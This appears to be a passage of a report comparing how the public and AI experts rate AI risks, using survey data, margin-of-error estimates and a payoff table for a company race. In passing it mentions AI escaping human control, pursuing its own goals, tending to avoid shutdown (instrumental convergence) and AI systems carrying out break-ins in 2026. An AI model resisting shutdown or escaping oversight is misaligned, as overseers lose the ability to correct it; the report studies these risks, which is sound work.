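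| Within ten years, AI … | Likelihood: experts | Likelihood: public | Risk: experts | Risk: public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| destroys humanity | −76 | −20 | 31 | 42 |
| can no longer be controlled by humans | −24 | 18 | 44 | 57 |
| is misused by criminals | 91 | 68 | 78 | 68 |
| prefers certain groups of people | 67 | 13 | 62 | 38 |
| Average of all 71 statements | 25 | 13 | 19 | 35 |

On average, the public saw more risk and less benefit in AI than the experts did. The public also gave risk more weight relative to benefit when judging AI overall. Benefits influenced the public's judgment about twice as much as risks did, and the experts' judgment about three times as much.

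One of the largest disagreements about likelihood was over the destruction of humanity, which the public thought more likely than the experts did. The public thought misuse by criminals less likely than the experts did. If these experts are the benchmark, the public gives too much weight to the first risk and too little to the second.

The individual scores are uncertain because each participant judged only 15 of the 71 statements, so about 25 experts and 230 members of the public rated each one. Given the typical spread of answers, the margin of error for a comparison between groups of that size is roughly 27 points. The 56-point gap on the destruction of humanity is too large to be due to chance, but many smaller gaps could be.

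The public's answers also stayed closer to the middle of the scale. People who aren't sure often choose a middle option, which would make unlikely events seem too likely and likely events not likely enough, as in the table. An average of −20 may reflect uncertainty about the end of humanity more than a belief that it could well happen by 2034.

On the scale from positive to negative, the public rated misuse by criminals (−66) as worse than the destruction of humanity (−43), which suggests that participants did not take every statement literally. Some people may have given a milder rating to a scenario they found silly, and careless answers would also pull an average towards zero. Either way, these ratings are a poor measure of how bad people think extinction would be.

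The American comparison is Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, published in 2025 from surveys the year before. It found that 51% of adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 15% of experts. The groups agreed about some dangers and not others:

| Extremely or very concerned about | Public | Experts |
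|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information | 66% | 70% |
| Bias | 55% | 55% |
| Job losses | 56% | 25% |
| Loss of human connection | 57% | 37% |

Experts may be less concerned partly because they expect to do well themselves. In the same report, 76% of them thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Both groups could be right, because demand for AI specialists can rise while other people lose their jobs. In that case, the experts' optimism about their own lives would be weak evidence of what the public should expect.

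O'Donovan and colleagues found a similar gap when they compared their international sample of researchers with a 2023 survey of the British public. Among researchers, 9% thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, compared with 28% of the public. Yet both groups chose the same top three from a list of possible harms: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime.

In general, the public is more worried about AI than experts are. So a claim that people give AI risk too little weight has to be about particular dangers, such as the 24 that a panel of 272 experts rated for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The comparisons between the public and experts used answers from 2024 or earlier, before the incidents and warnings of 2026.

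### The case that public debate overstates extinction

Some researchers think the public hears far too much about extinction. O'Donovan and colleagues argue that a few powerful voices dominate the debate and that most AI researchers have more ordinary concerns. Nearly a quarter of the answers in their survey mentioned bad, excessive or uncritical use of AI. On this view, AI is a "normal" technology whose dangers depend on who uses it and how, and people should judge it as they judge other technologies.

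O'Donovan and colleagues also object to asking for probabilities. A researcher who has never thought about extinction will still give a number if a survey requires one, and the median doesn't show how unsure everyone was. The question suggests the danger to respondents and gives them no way to say that something else matters more. They add that AI Impacts has a particular interest in existential risk.

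News coverage makes survey estimates sound firmer than they are. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* noted that headlines about the 2023 survey all gave some version of a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. Gizmodo reported that leading AI scientists saw a 5% chance of AI becoming uncontrollable and wiping out humanity, but left out the possibility that people survive but are left powerless. The survey paper had warned against treating experts' predictions as a reliable guide to the truth.

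Extinction is also hard to bring about. Humans live all over the world, and some depend much less than others on the infrastructure that a catastrophe might destroy. In Brauner and colleagues' study, the experts' average answer on the destruction of humanity was close to "will not happen", the bottom of the scale.

Finally, O'Donovan and colleagues worry that talk of extinction alienates the public and discourages people from taking part in decisions about harms they understand well, like misinformation. They would prefer policymakers to concentrate on those harms.

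This case is persuasive that headlines shouldn't present a median of guesses as a measurement, but less persuasive about how much attention extinction deserves. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, 51% of researchers gave extinction or a similar loss of power a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave it at least 25%. A danger that so many researchers take seriously could deserve a large share of public attention even if few of them call it their greatest worry. A survey of researchers also can't show that warnings alienate the public.

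Complaints about the quality of the AI Impacts sample also apply to the survey by O'Donovan and colleagues. AI Impacts analysed 1,580 replies to 19,874 invitations, or about 8%. O'Donovan and colleagues analysed 4,260 replies to 99,516 invitations, or about 4%. Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, argues in its *FAQ* that people underrate the surveys' method because they misunderstand it.

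More recent evidence partly supports each side. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that the website Cybernews surveyed 103 AI researchers in October 2026. Most saw the major risks in how people use AI and in its effects on society, but 64% also found it very or somewhat plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. With so few respondents, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points even if the sample was random.

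### Whether people who build AI are good judges of its dangers

Someone can be excellent at building AI systems without having studied how those systems might escape control. Field found that 63% of experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term covers an AI system's tendency to avoid being shut down whatever its goal is, which is a central step in the argument that AI could be dangerous. Field quotes Yampolskiy's comparison of people who build AI to software developers, who aren't necessarily experts in cybersecurity.

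Experts who knew the concept better were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. Field suggests that unfamiliarity may be causing some of the scepticism. But the correlation was weak (−0.23, or about 5% of the variation), and the scepticism could instead be causing the unfamiliarity, since researchers who find the subject unconvincing have little reason to read about it. Reading a short article on AI safety changed participants' views only slightly, if at all.

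Money may also affect experts' judgment. In Pew's survey, 60% of experts at universities lacked confidence that companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% at private companies. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers at firms were more likely to say that the public worries too much. People who work at a company may know more about its precautions, but they also have reasons to think well of it.

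Career choices could distort the estimates even if every expert is honest. Someone who believes that advanced AI will probably kill everyone may refuse to work on it, which would leave more optimistic people in the field. AI safety, however, attracts people because they are already worried, so using safety researchers as the benchmark instead of AI researchers would introduce the opposite selection bias.

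Financial interest can't explain all expert opinion. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many of the experts who signed the 2023 statement on extinction are independent of the industry. Some of the most alarming estimates also come from people who helped build the technology. Christiano, for example, said in September 2026 that he saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control catastrophically and irreversibly in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*).

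AI researchers' opinions are still evidence. Researchers know better than most people what current systems can do and where they fail, which matters a great deal for questions about the next few years. They have much less of an advantage in judging whether governments would react in time or whether scattered groups of humans could survive a catastrophe. Brauner and colleagues cite research in which experts' forecasts were only slightly more accurate than laypeople's, even in the experts' own fields.

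Expert opinion also goes out of date. When AI Impacts asked researchers in December 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic about the next five years, 34% chose faster and 34% chose slower. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a survey in which more than half of researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. The two surveys had different samples and questions, so the change may be smaller than it looks. Even so, a critic who uses expert opinion as a benchmark should use recent surveys.

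### What a fair claim has to specify

A fair claim that people give a risk too little weight has to state:

- the exact outcome, with a deadline and any conditions, such as extinction by 2100 if governments pass no new laws
- whether people are wrong about its probability, its rank or what to do about it
- whose views the claim describes, and when pollsters collected them
- the benchmark, and why it is more likely to be right than the public

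A critic who says the public underestimates a risk's probability compared with experts should also check that both groups answered the same question. Suppose the median American gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 1% chance and the median AI researcher gave it 8%. The two groups would disagree, but to show that the public is wrong, the critic would still have to explain why the researchers' judgment is better on this question.

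Anyone who claims that people rank a risk too low has to explain how they are comparing different kinds of harm. People who value those harms differently can then reject the ranking without disputing any facts. To claim that people do too little about a risk, researchers need to ask the same person how likely they think the danger is, what they think would reduce it, and what they have done.

Expert disagreement doesn't make every lay opinion equally defensible. A critic could judge lay opinions against a range of expert estimates instead of a single number. A 3% chance of extinction or a permanent loss of human power is within the range that informed people accept. Calling that outcome impossible requires a much stronger argument than estimating 3%, because half of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey put the chance at 10% or more.

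## Which AI risks people discount

The German study of 71 statements suggested that people can give some AI risks more weight than experts do and others less, but its experts were academics who work on AI in general. In late 2025, a larger panel of people who work on AI's dangers ranked 24 risks. American surveys have measured how the public ranks some of the same risks, so we can compare the rankings risk by risk to see which ones people discount.

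A claim that people discount a risk is supported if they give it clearly less weight than a suitable benchmark. It is mixed if the evidence points both ways, and untested if nobody has asked people a question that could settle it.

### How 272 experts ranked 24 risks

A team led by researchers at MIT used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, panellists see how the others answered and why, without names, and can revise their own answers. Anonymity makes it harder for a famous member to sway the rest, and sharing reasons clears up disagreements that arise only from different readings of a definition. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 214 of the 272 experts completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025.

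For each risk, experts imagined two versions of the next five years. In "business as usual", companies and governments take no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce them. Experts then divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5). Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the chances of the five levels, the expected severity is:

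severity = 1 × *p*₁ + 2 × *p*₂ + 3 × *p*₃ + 4 × *p*₄ + 5 × *p*₅

An expert who gave the levels 5%, 15%, 30%, 30% and 20% would arrive at 3.45. Five risks averaged about that much under business as usual:

- dangerous capabilities (3.49), meaning abilities such as deceiving people or designing weapons, whether a person misuses them or the system acts by itself
- competitive dynamics (3.49), meaning a race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems
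- weapons and cyberattacks (3.49)
- power centralization (3.47)
- false information (3.44), meaning falsehoods that AI spreads by accident

The order within this group means little, since 0.05 points separate the first from the fifth. The chances of catastrophe vary more, from 12.8% for false information to 21.5% for dangerous capabilities.

Under business as usual, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With pragmatic mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. These figures can't be added together because the risks overlap. For example, using AI to make a biological weapon could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

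The scale also stops at 5, so a risk that could end humanity can score the same as one that costs $100 billion. The results therefore don't rank risks by expected loss. The researchers first set the financial threshold at $10 billion and raised it because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year. This makes the panel a reasonable benchmark for large harms before 2030, but a poor one for human extinction this century.

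### Who was on the panel

To join the panel, people needed at least two years' experience working on AI risk or three substantive pieces of research. Among those who named their type of employer, 45% worked at universities, 24% at other research organisations and 4% at companies that build the most advanced AI, according to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The panel also included staff of the British and Korean AI safety institutes and risk specialists from financial firms, according to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*. About 79% came from Europe or North America.

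Two features of the study probably pushed the estimates up. Some panellists volunteered, and experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than those who don't. Panellists also estimated severity only for the risks they knew well, so specialists judged the importance of their own specialty. The number of experts per risk ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. The researchers add that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

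One question avoided the second problem because all 272 experts saw the full list and picked up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization (23.5%), disinformation and influence (22.1%), and dangerous capabilities and the loss of a shared sense of reality (21.6% each). Competitive dynamics, which tied for first on severity, was not in the top five. Most polls of the public also measure concern, so this question is the closer match to them. The experts had no agreed priority, since just over a quarter of them picked even the most popular choice.

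### How the public ranks AI risks

In *Study Report*, Travis M. asked 403 Americans in October 2025 to rate their concern about 16 possible harms from 0 (not at all concerned) to 4 (extremely concerned). Misinformation came first (3.20), followed by scams (3.11), authoritarian control (3.05), job losses (2.80) and concentration of power (2.74). These average scores come from a reader's comment on Travis M.'s post on the forum LessWrong.

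Many neighbouring scores are too close to rank with confidence. When the same *n* people rate two items, the margin of error for the difference is roughly 1.96 × *s* × √(2(1 − *r*)/*n*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the answers and *r* is the correlation between the items. With this survey's average correlation of 0.48 and an assumed standard deviation of 1.3, which is plausible for a scale of this length, the margin is about 0.13 points. Chance could therefore explain why misinformation ranked above scams (a gap of 0.09), but probably not why authoritarian control ranked above job losses (a gap of 0.25).

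People who worry about one AI harm also tend to worry about the others. A single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in answers. A high score for any one harm may reflect unease about AI as a whole, so the ranking of harms is more informative than the scores.

In an October 2026 poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos, 33% of Americans rated the risk of extinction from AI as "high". The share was 73% for AI hacking into secure computers, 65% for the elimination of many jobs, 62% for people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% for greater inequality.

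The table sets these lists side by side. The expert figures are for business as usual, and "over 10%" and "over 5%" are minimums.

| Danger | Experts: chance of catastrophe by 2030 | Travis M.: rank out of 16 (average) | ABC poll: high risk | Do the categories match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | – | – | No lay equivalent |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | Autonomous weapons 6th | Hacking 73% | Poorly: experts judged malware and every kind of weapon together |
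| Concentration of power | 18% | 5th (2.74) | – | Partly: the experts' category includes unfair sharing of benefits |
| AI pursuing its own goals | About 17% | Superintelligence 13th | Extinction 33% | Poorly: these are three different things |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | – | – | No lay equivalent |
| False information | 12.8% | 1st (3.20) | – | Partly: experts judged accidental falsehoods, the public also deepfakes |
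| Job losses and inequality | Over 10% | Jobs 4th (2.80), inequality 11th | Jobs 65%, inequality 54% | Partly: experts judged the two together |
| Environmental harm | Over 10% | – | – | No lay equivalent |
| Disinformation and surveillance | Over 5% | Authoritarian control 3rd (3.05) | – | Partly: the experts' category is not limited to governments |
| Fraud and scams | Over 5% | 2nd (3.11) | – | Closely |
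| Loss of human decision-making | Over 5% | 7th (2.5 to 2.7) | 62% | Partly: the ABC question may concern personal decisions |
| Suffering of AI systems | Unreliable | 16th (below 2) | – | No usable expert figure |

Only one row matches closely, and the surveys differ in date and in what they measure. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI* warns that results in this field depend heavily on framing, sampling and timing. The order of concerns also changes from poll to poll. Bias came tenth in Travis M.'s ranking, but 81% of the 1,519 people in Verasight's *What worries people about AI* (2026) were at least somewhat concerned about it, almost as many as were concerned about job losses (82%) and misinformation (86%). Small differences in rank are therefore poor evidence that people discount a risk.

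### Risks the public already takes seriously

Several of the experts' leading concerns also rank high with the public. Hacking tops the ABC list, and the experts chose weapons and cyberattacks more often than any other risk. In the earlier German study, the public thought criminal misuse less likely than the experts did. The break-ins by AI systems in the summer of 2026 may have narrowed that gap, although the two surveys covered different countries and asked different questions.

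Authoritarian control, which covered surveillance, manipulation and the suppression of freedoms, came third in Travis M.'s ranking. Americans also worry about how hostile governments could use AI. In an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll, 77% were concerned about "political chaos caused by U.S. rivals", according to GovTech's *What percentage of Americans think AI is bad for humanity?* Fewer were concerned about permanent job losses (71%) or AI replacing in-person relationships (66%).

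The public worries more about AI's effect on jobs than most AI experts do. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* covers a Bentley University and Gallup poll in which nearly eight in ten Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country over the next decade, and only 6% expected it to increase them. New Space Economy reports that 73% of AI experts, but only 23% of the American public, expected AI to have a positive effect on how people do their jobs. The two findings aren't directly comparable, since AI could improve most jobs and still eliminate some.

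The public may not be overestimating this risk. Inequality and unemployment was one of the five categories that the Delphi panel kept above 10% even with pragmatic mitigations. On this subject, specialists in AI risk seem closer to the public than to AI experts in general.

Scams are the clearest case of a danger that the public ranks higher than the panel does. The public put them second, while they appeared in neither of the panel's top fives. The two groups may be answering different questions. Scams happen to many people but rarely cause a catastrophe, so they rank low on a scale based on deaths and billions of dollars. For this reason, the reader who commented on Travis M.'s post would reverse the public's top five, putting concentration of power and job losses above deepfakes and scams. Someone who cares most about harms they are likely to experience could defend the public's order.

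### Biological threats

People may underestimate how likely AI is to help someone create a dangerous virus. The main evidence is Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), a survey whose respondents generally expected AI to make their lives worse. Yet when asked about AI's effect on various problems over the next five years, they expected it to help most with "biosecurity and pandemic prevention". High earners expected an even larger benefit in this area.

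The apparent sharp contrast with expert opinion is hard to interpret because the item combines stopping people from using AI to make a biological weapon with coping with the next natural pandemic. Most respondents probably had the natural pandemic in mind so soon after COVID-19. Someone can reasonably expect AI to speed up vaccine development and also to help attackers. The item is also worded in terms of protection, which encourages people to think about what AI could prevent.

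Respondents also rated biosecurity as less of a problem today than anything else on the list except AI. This suggests they give biological threats little priority, whether or not AI is involved.

The Demand Progress survey is weak evidence in the other direction. Most respondents agreed with its statement about dangerous uses of AI, but biological weapons were only one of the examples in that statement.

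The experts' estimate is just as unclear, because the panel's 21% covers malware, autonomous weapons, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons together, not engineered pandemics alone. The claim that people discount biological threats is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. A better survey would have one question about how likely AI is to help someone release a deadly virus and a separate one about vaccines.

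### Loss of control and superintelligence

People seem to rank superintelligence low among the dangers of AI without thinking it especially unlikely. It ranked thirteenth of the 16 concerns in Travis M.'s survey, and extinction received the fewest "high" answers of the five risks in the ABC poll.

People can still be concerned about a risk that ranks low. Superintelligence ranked just above low-quality AI content, which averaged 2.24, so it must have averaged at least 2.24, which is above "somewhat concerned". Travis M. also introduced superintelligence as a "hypothetical scenario", which may have lowered its score. He did not use that phrase for scams or job losses.

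The CAIS statement on AI ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* argues that people who reject the statement may object to this comparison and still think the danger from AI is large.

The experts' rankings differ less from the public's than one might expect. The category on the Delphi list closest to the risk from superintelligence is AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human ones. The panel gave it about a 17% chance of causing a catastrophe under business as usual and 9% with pragmatic mitigations, but it was in neither of the experts' top fives. Some panellists doubted that AI has goals of its own. Dangerous capabilities made both lists, but that category includes misuse by people. The forecast also ends in 2030, so an expert who expects superintelligence in 2035 would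 have no reason to give it much weight.

However, in the German study, which offers the best comparison of probability estimates, the public thought it more likely than the experts did that AI would escape human control or destroy humanity within ten years.

The priority people give AI as a whole may also be changing. GZERO Media (2026) reports on a Public First survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including India, Nigeria and Brazil. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security. This is hard to reconcile with the low priority that Europeans and Americans gave AI in the Seismic survey a year earlier, although the countries and questions differ. The result also does not show whether people were thinking about loss of control or about their jobs.

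There is some evidence that people rank loss of control too low, but little evidence that they think it is less likely than experts do.

### Gradual handover of decisions

Americans already see a gradual loss of control as a danger. In Travis M.'s ranking, "ceding of more and more control to AIs" came seventh, six places above superintelligence. His definition described humans having less control over decisions and the future, so it covered society as well as individuals. The 62% in the ABC poll is consistent with this.

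By contrast, loss of human agency was in neither of the experts' top-five lists. This may be partly because the scale they used to rate severity covered ten areas of harm, such as deaths, financial loss and privacy, but not lost autonomy. The researchers acknowledge that experts may have found it easier to picture a security disaster in these terms than a slow change in society. Relying too heavily on AI, a closely related risk, came eighth when experts chose their top concerns but twentieth by severity, which suggests that they cared about something the scale left out.

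If people discount this risk, they probably do so through their actions, since they say they don't want AI in charge but use it more and more. Growing use is weak evidence of this, however, because someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has not given up any control over the government.

The claim that people do too little is untested. To test it, researchers would have to ask about the decisions that matter. For example, they could describe a hospital or welfare office where staff no longer have time to check an AI's recommendations, then ask people whether they would accept this and what they would give up to prevent it.

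### Concentration of power

Concentration of power was the second most common top concern among experts, and the panel gave it an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. The public placed it fifth of 16 risks, with a score too close to that of job losses to rank one above the other. If the public gives it too low a priority, it is only slightly too low.

Americans apparently worry more about someone using AI to watch and silence them than about someone owning the most powerful systems. Authoritarian control scored 0.31 points higher than concentration of power, a difference that chance would not easily explain. Travis M.'s short definitions of both risks mention powerful organisations, but the first describes surveillance and repression, while the second describes a few people or companies monopolising advanced AI.

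This might be a blind spot, because a company that controlled superintelligence could gain enormous power without spying on anyone. But the experts don't clearly disagree with the public. They chose power centralization only slightly more often than the category that includes surveillance, a difference of about four people out of 272.

Pollsters should ask about concentration of power separately from inequality. The experts' category combines the two, but the public treats them differently. Inequality came eleventh in Travis M.'s ranking, and conservatives were somewhat less concerned about it (a correlation of −0.22). He found no such link for concentration of power. A poll that asked only about the gap between rich and poor would miss conservatives who dislike a few companies running everything.

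Overall, the evidence is mixed and leans against the claim that people discount this risk.

### Suffering of AI systems

Respondents to Travis M.'s survey were least concerned about the possibility that AI systems could suffer. It was the only concern with an average below "somewhat concerned". Its confidence interval did not overlap with any other, which makes this result much firmer than most of the others.

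He suggests two explanations. People may think that AI can't suffer, or that its suffering wouldn't matter morally. The first is a factual belief, although scientists have no agreed test for machine consciousness. The second is a value judgment, which experts can't disprove by measurement. He also notes that well-known figures in the industry often talk about superintelligence but rarely about AI suffering. Concern was slightly higher among religious and spiritual people, but each trait explained less than 3% of the variation in concern.

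The Delphi study can't supply a benchmark. Its severity scale had no column for harm to AI systems, so the researchers told experts to adapt the one on human and civil rights. Many found this difficult, and some were unsure whether they were judging harm to AI or harm to people. The researchers left the results out of their main charts and warned readers not to take the low ratings as a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

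There is strong evidence that people in this sample care less about AI suffering than about other AI risks. No one has tested whether they care too little, and no one can until we have a defensible estimate of how likely AI suffering is and some agreement on how much it would matter.

### Risks that questionnaires leave out

A risk can look neglected because nobody asked about it. Travis M.'s list omits environmental harm, which he names among the concerns that became more prominent during the study. The Delphi panel gave it a 12% chance of causing a catastrophe even with pragmatic mitigations, as high as any other risk, though only 34 experts judged it. EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from an energy institute at the University of Chicago, found that 72% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about it and 41% were at least very concerned.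 Comparing only Travis M.'s list with the panel's could therefore wrongly suggest that the public overlooks the environment.

Similarly, the panel rated governance failure as a serious risk, but neither lay ranking includes it. When the polling firm Civiqs let Americans explain in their own words why they thought AI was unsafe, the three main reasons were insufficient control and regulation, inaccurate information, and misuse (*Public Perceptions of AI*, 2025). These unprompted answers are fairly good evidence that people have not overlooked weak regulation.

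There is no such evidence on whether the public discounts other risks. Neither lay ranking covers dangers from many AI systems interacting, such as collusion or a chain of failures. Neither has a category for dangerous capabilities, although people may have had them in mind when they answered questions about weapons or superintelligence.

Competitive dynamics is the most important omission because it tied for the highest severity in the expert ranking. The panel put the chance that a race would lead to catastrophe at 16.6% under business as usual and 7% with pragmatic mitigations. This drop may mean that experts think modest measures could do a lot to slow a race, but the researchers point out that a higher starting estimate can also fall further.

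These rankings don't show whether people discount competition, which differs from the other risks because it is mainly a cause of harm rather than a harm itself. Someone who fears an unsafe AI system may already assume that a company will rush to release it, or may never have thought about why a company would. Pollsters can't tell these two people apart with a list of harms, so they have to ask about competition directly.

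## How people see the race between companies and between countries

Competition pushes rival companies and states to move faster and spend less on safety than each would choose alone. Experts rate this pressure, called competitive dynamics, among the most severe risks from AI. It is harder to picture than a scam or a lost job. To see the danger, a person has to notice that several companies can each make a sensible choice and together produce a result none wants.

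### Why a company that fears disaster may still hurry

Suppose two companies are each developing a powerful AI system. Each can either test thoroughly and release late, or hurry. The market is worth 100 points. Companies that move at the same pace get 50 each, but if only one hurries, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. Each company that hurries also adds 15 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, in which each company would lose 100 points.

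If A hurries alone, A can expect 80 − 0.15 × 100 = 65, and B can expect 20 − 0.15 × 100 = 5. If both hurry, each can expect 50 − 0.30 × 100 = 20.

| | B takes care | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A takes care | A 50, B 50 | A 5, B 65 |
| A hurries | A 65, B 5 | A 20, B 20 |

Company A gains 15 points by hurrying, whatever company B does. It gets 65 instead of 50 if B takes care, and 20 instead of 5 if B hurries. B faces the same choice, so both hurry and get 20, although each would have got 50 if both had taken care. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The same payoffs can describe a race between two countries.

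Whether hurrying is a company's better choice depends on how much it would lose in a disaster. Hurrying always wins it 30 extra points of the market, but adds an expected loss equal to 15% of what it would lose in a disaster. If a disaster would lose it more than 200 points, the added expected loss exceeds 30 and taking care becomes the better choice. A chief executive who expected to die in the disaster might well put the loss that high. They could still hurry, but would need another reason, such as believing that the technology is safer in their hands than in a rival's.

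### Bad people or a bad situation

Someone who hears that an AI company skipped its safety tests might conclude that its leaders are greedy or reckless. Another explanation is that if the company had run the tests, it would have lost customers and investors to a rival that skipped them.

These explanations lead to different remedies. If the people are the problem, customers can switch to a company they trust more, and boards can dismiss bad executives. In the example, though, this would have a limited effect. If A appoints a chief executive who takes care while B hurries, the chance of a disaster falls from 30% to 15%, but A's result falls from 20 to 5, and its investors may soon want to reinstate the old chief executive.

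If the situation is the problem, the remedy has to change what both companies stand to gain. A fine of 20 points for hurrying would be enough. A company would then get 45 points for hurrying and 50 for taking care if its rival was careful, or 0 for hurrying and 5 for taking care if its rival hurried. A promise between the companies would work only if each could check that the other was keeping it, because each would still gain 15 points by secretly breaking it.

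Greed and pressure from rivals can both explain why the same company rushes. Regulation restrains executives in either case, so wide support for it doesn't show which explanation people have in mind. People can also know that companies want money without understanding the race, because a company with no rivals would want money too but could spend another year on tests.

### What people say about AI companies

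In the Reuters/Ipsos poll of September 2026, 73% of Americans surveyed worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from causing serious harm to society, The Straits Times reported. Most respondents also wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards.

Distrust is just as common when pollsters ask about it directly. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) asked 2,257 likely voters whether they trusted the companies developing AI "to adequately prioritize safety". 12% did and 70% did not, including majorities of both Democrats (78%) and Republicans (58%). Demand Progress campaigns for regulation, but its result is close to that of Reuters/Ipsos.

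Opinion was more evenly divided in the Seismic Foundation's 2025 survey, where 42% doubted that AI developers have the public's interests and safety in mind and 33% did not. The survey included four European countries, which may explain some of the difference. But its question was about companies' intentions, while the Reuters/Ipsos question was about their conduct. Someone who understands the payoff table could say that a company means well and still does too little. Fewer people doubted companies' intentions than their conduct, as you would expect if some blame the situation, but the surveys differ in too many other ways to establish that.

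In May 2026, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 Americans what AI companies were trying to achieve by encouraging the use of AI. Respondents could say yes to any of four aims:

- giving themselves more power (78%)
- replacing human workers (78%)
- making scientific and medical advances (71%)
- making tasks easier for people (68%)

At least 49% of respondents must have thought that companies were seeking both power and scientific advances (78 + 71 − 100), so about half the public or more has a mixed view of the companies' motives. But keeping up with rivals wasn't one of the four aims in the survey, so we can't tell from the answers how many people think competition drives the companies.

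Other polls leave out competition too. In the 2025 Axios Harris 100 Poll, 77% said businesses should get AI right even if that meant slower progress, and 23% preferred to rush and risk mistakes, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). The wording implies that each business is free to choose its pace, so respondents who suspected that a careful business would lose its customers could not say so.

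People may have learned to distrust AI companies without thinking about competition. In an August 2023 AI Policy Institute poll, 82% of voters didn't trust the companies to regulate themselves. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* quoted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, who thought people had learned from a decade of crises caused by technology, especially social media. Trippenbach and colleagues see AI as part of a wider "grievance complex". In their survey, wealthier people were more optimistic about AI and more likely to trust existing institutions. If distrust of AI companies is largely distrust of powerful institutions, it is weak evidence that people understand why a well-meaning company might hurry.

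### How to find out whether people see the incentives

A simple test would be to describe a company that released a powerful system before finishing its safety tests, and ask people why it did so. The share who mentioned rivals would be a minimum estimate of how many people understand the role of competition, since some who do would just write "money".

An experiment could do better by varying the story, telling some respondents that the company has no serious rival and others that it has five. Within each group, some would read about a chief executive known for caution and others about one known for recklessness. Everyone would say whether they expected the company to skip its tests. The number of rivals would not affect the answers of people who judge only by character, but people who see the incentive would expect more skipped tests with five rivals, even under the cautious executive.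 With 500 people reading about no rivals and 500 reading about five, chance alone would rarely produce a difference of more than about 6 percentage points.

Pollsters could also ask whether a strict safety rule would work if it applied only to the largest company. People who blame that company's leaders might say yes, while those who see a race between companies would expect its rivals to take advantage of the restriction.

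The nearest evidence is a Gallup survey in which majorities favoured companies working together on shared rules. Shared rules are the right kind of remedy for a race because, if every company has to slow down, none can gain by hurrying alone. But people could favour them just because rules and cooperation sound sensible.

Some people clearly recognise the logic of a race. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quoted Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, on competition with China. She objected to the attitude "they're doing it, so we have to do it". Her summary suggests that she understood the argument she was rejecting, but one interview can't show how many others understand it.

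### Slowing down and staying ahead of China

Three American polls from September 2026 seem to disagree about how much people care about the race with China. The Straits Times covered the Reuters/Ipsos poll, CBS News conducted its poll with YouGov, and *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) presented the AP-NORC poll.

| Poll | What respondents judged (paraphrased) | Result |
|---|---|---|
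| Reuters/Ipsos, 1,277 adults | Which matters more: that AI development is safe and responsible, or that the US stays ahead of the rest of the world | Safe development 73%, staying ahead 23% |
| CBS News/YouGov, 2,051 adults | Whether the US must develop AI faster than China, and what should happen to the pace of development | Most want to be faster than China; most also want to slow down; very few want to stop |
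| AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | How important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI | Extremely or very important: human control about 80%, competing with China just under 50% |

A person could consistently give the majority answer in all three polls. If 80% of AP-NORC's respondents called human control highly important and 45% said the same of competition, at least 25% must have said it of both (80 + 45 − 100). Someone who considers both highly important could still choose between them when Reuters/Ipsos asks which matters more.

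The two wishes in the CBS answers can both be met, because the United States could slow its AI development and still be faster than China. Suppose American AI improves by 10 units a year and Chinese AI by 8. If the United States slowed to 9, it would still be faster. The wishes conflict only if China doesn't slow down too and either China is nearly as fast or the American slowdown is large.

Most poll questions about slowing AI development don't specify who would slow down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% said slowing it would be a good thing and 13% said it would be bad. Some of the 55% may have pictured one company slowing down, and others the whole world. In the payoff table, if both sides slow down, each side's result rises from 20 to 50, but if only one does, its own result falls from 20 to 5. A person could reasonably support a joint slowdown and oppose a one-sided one.

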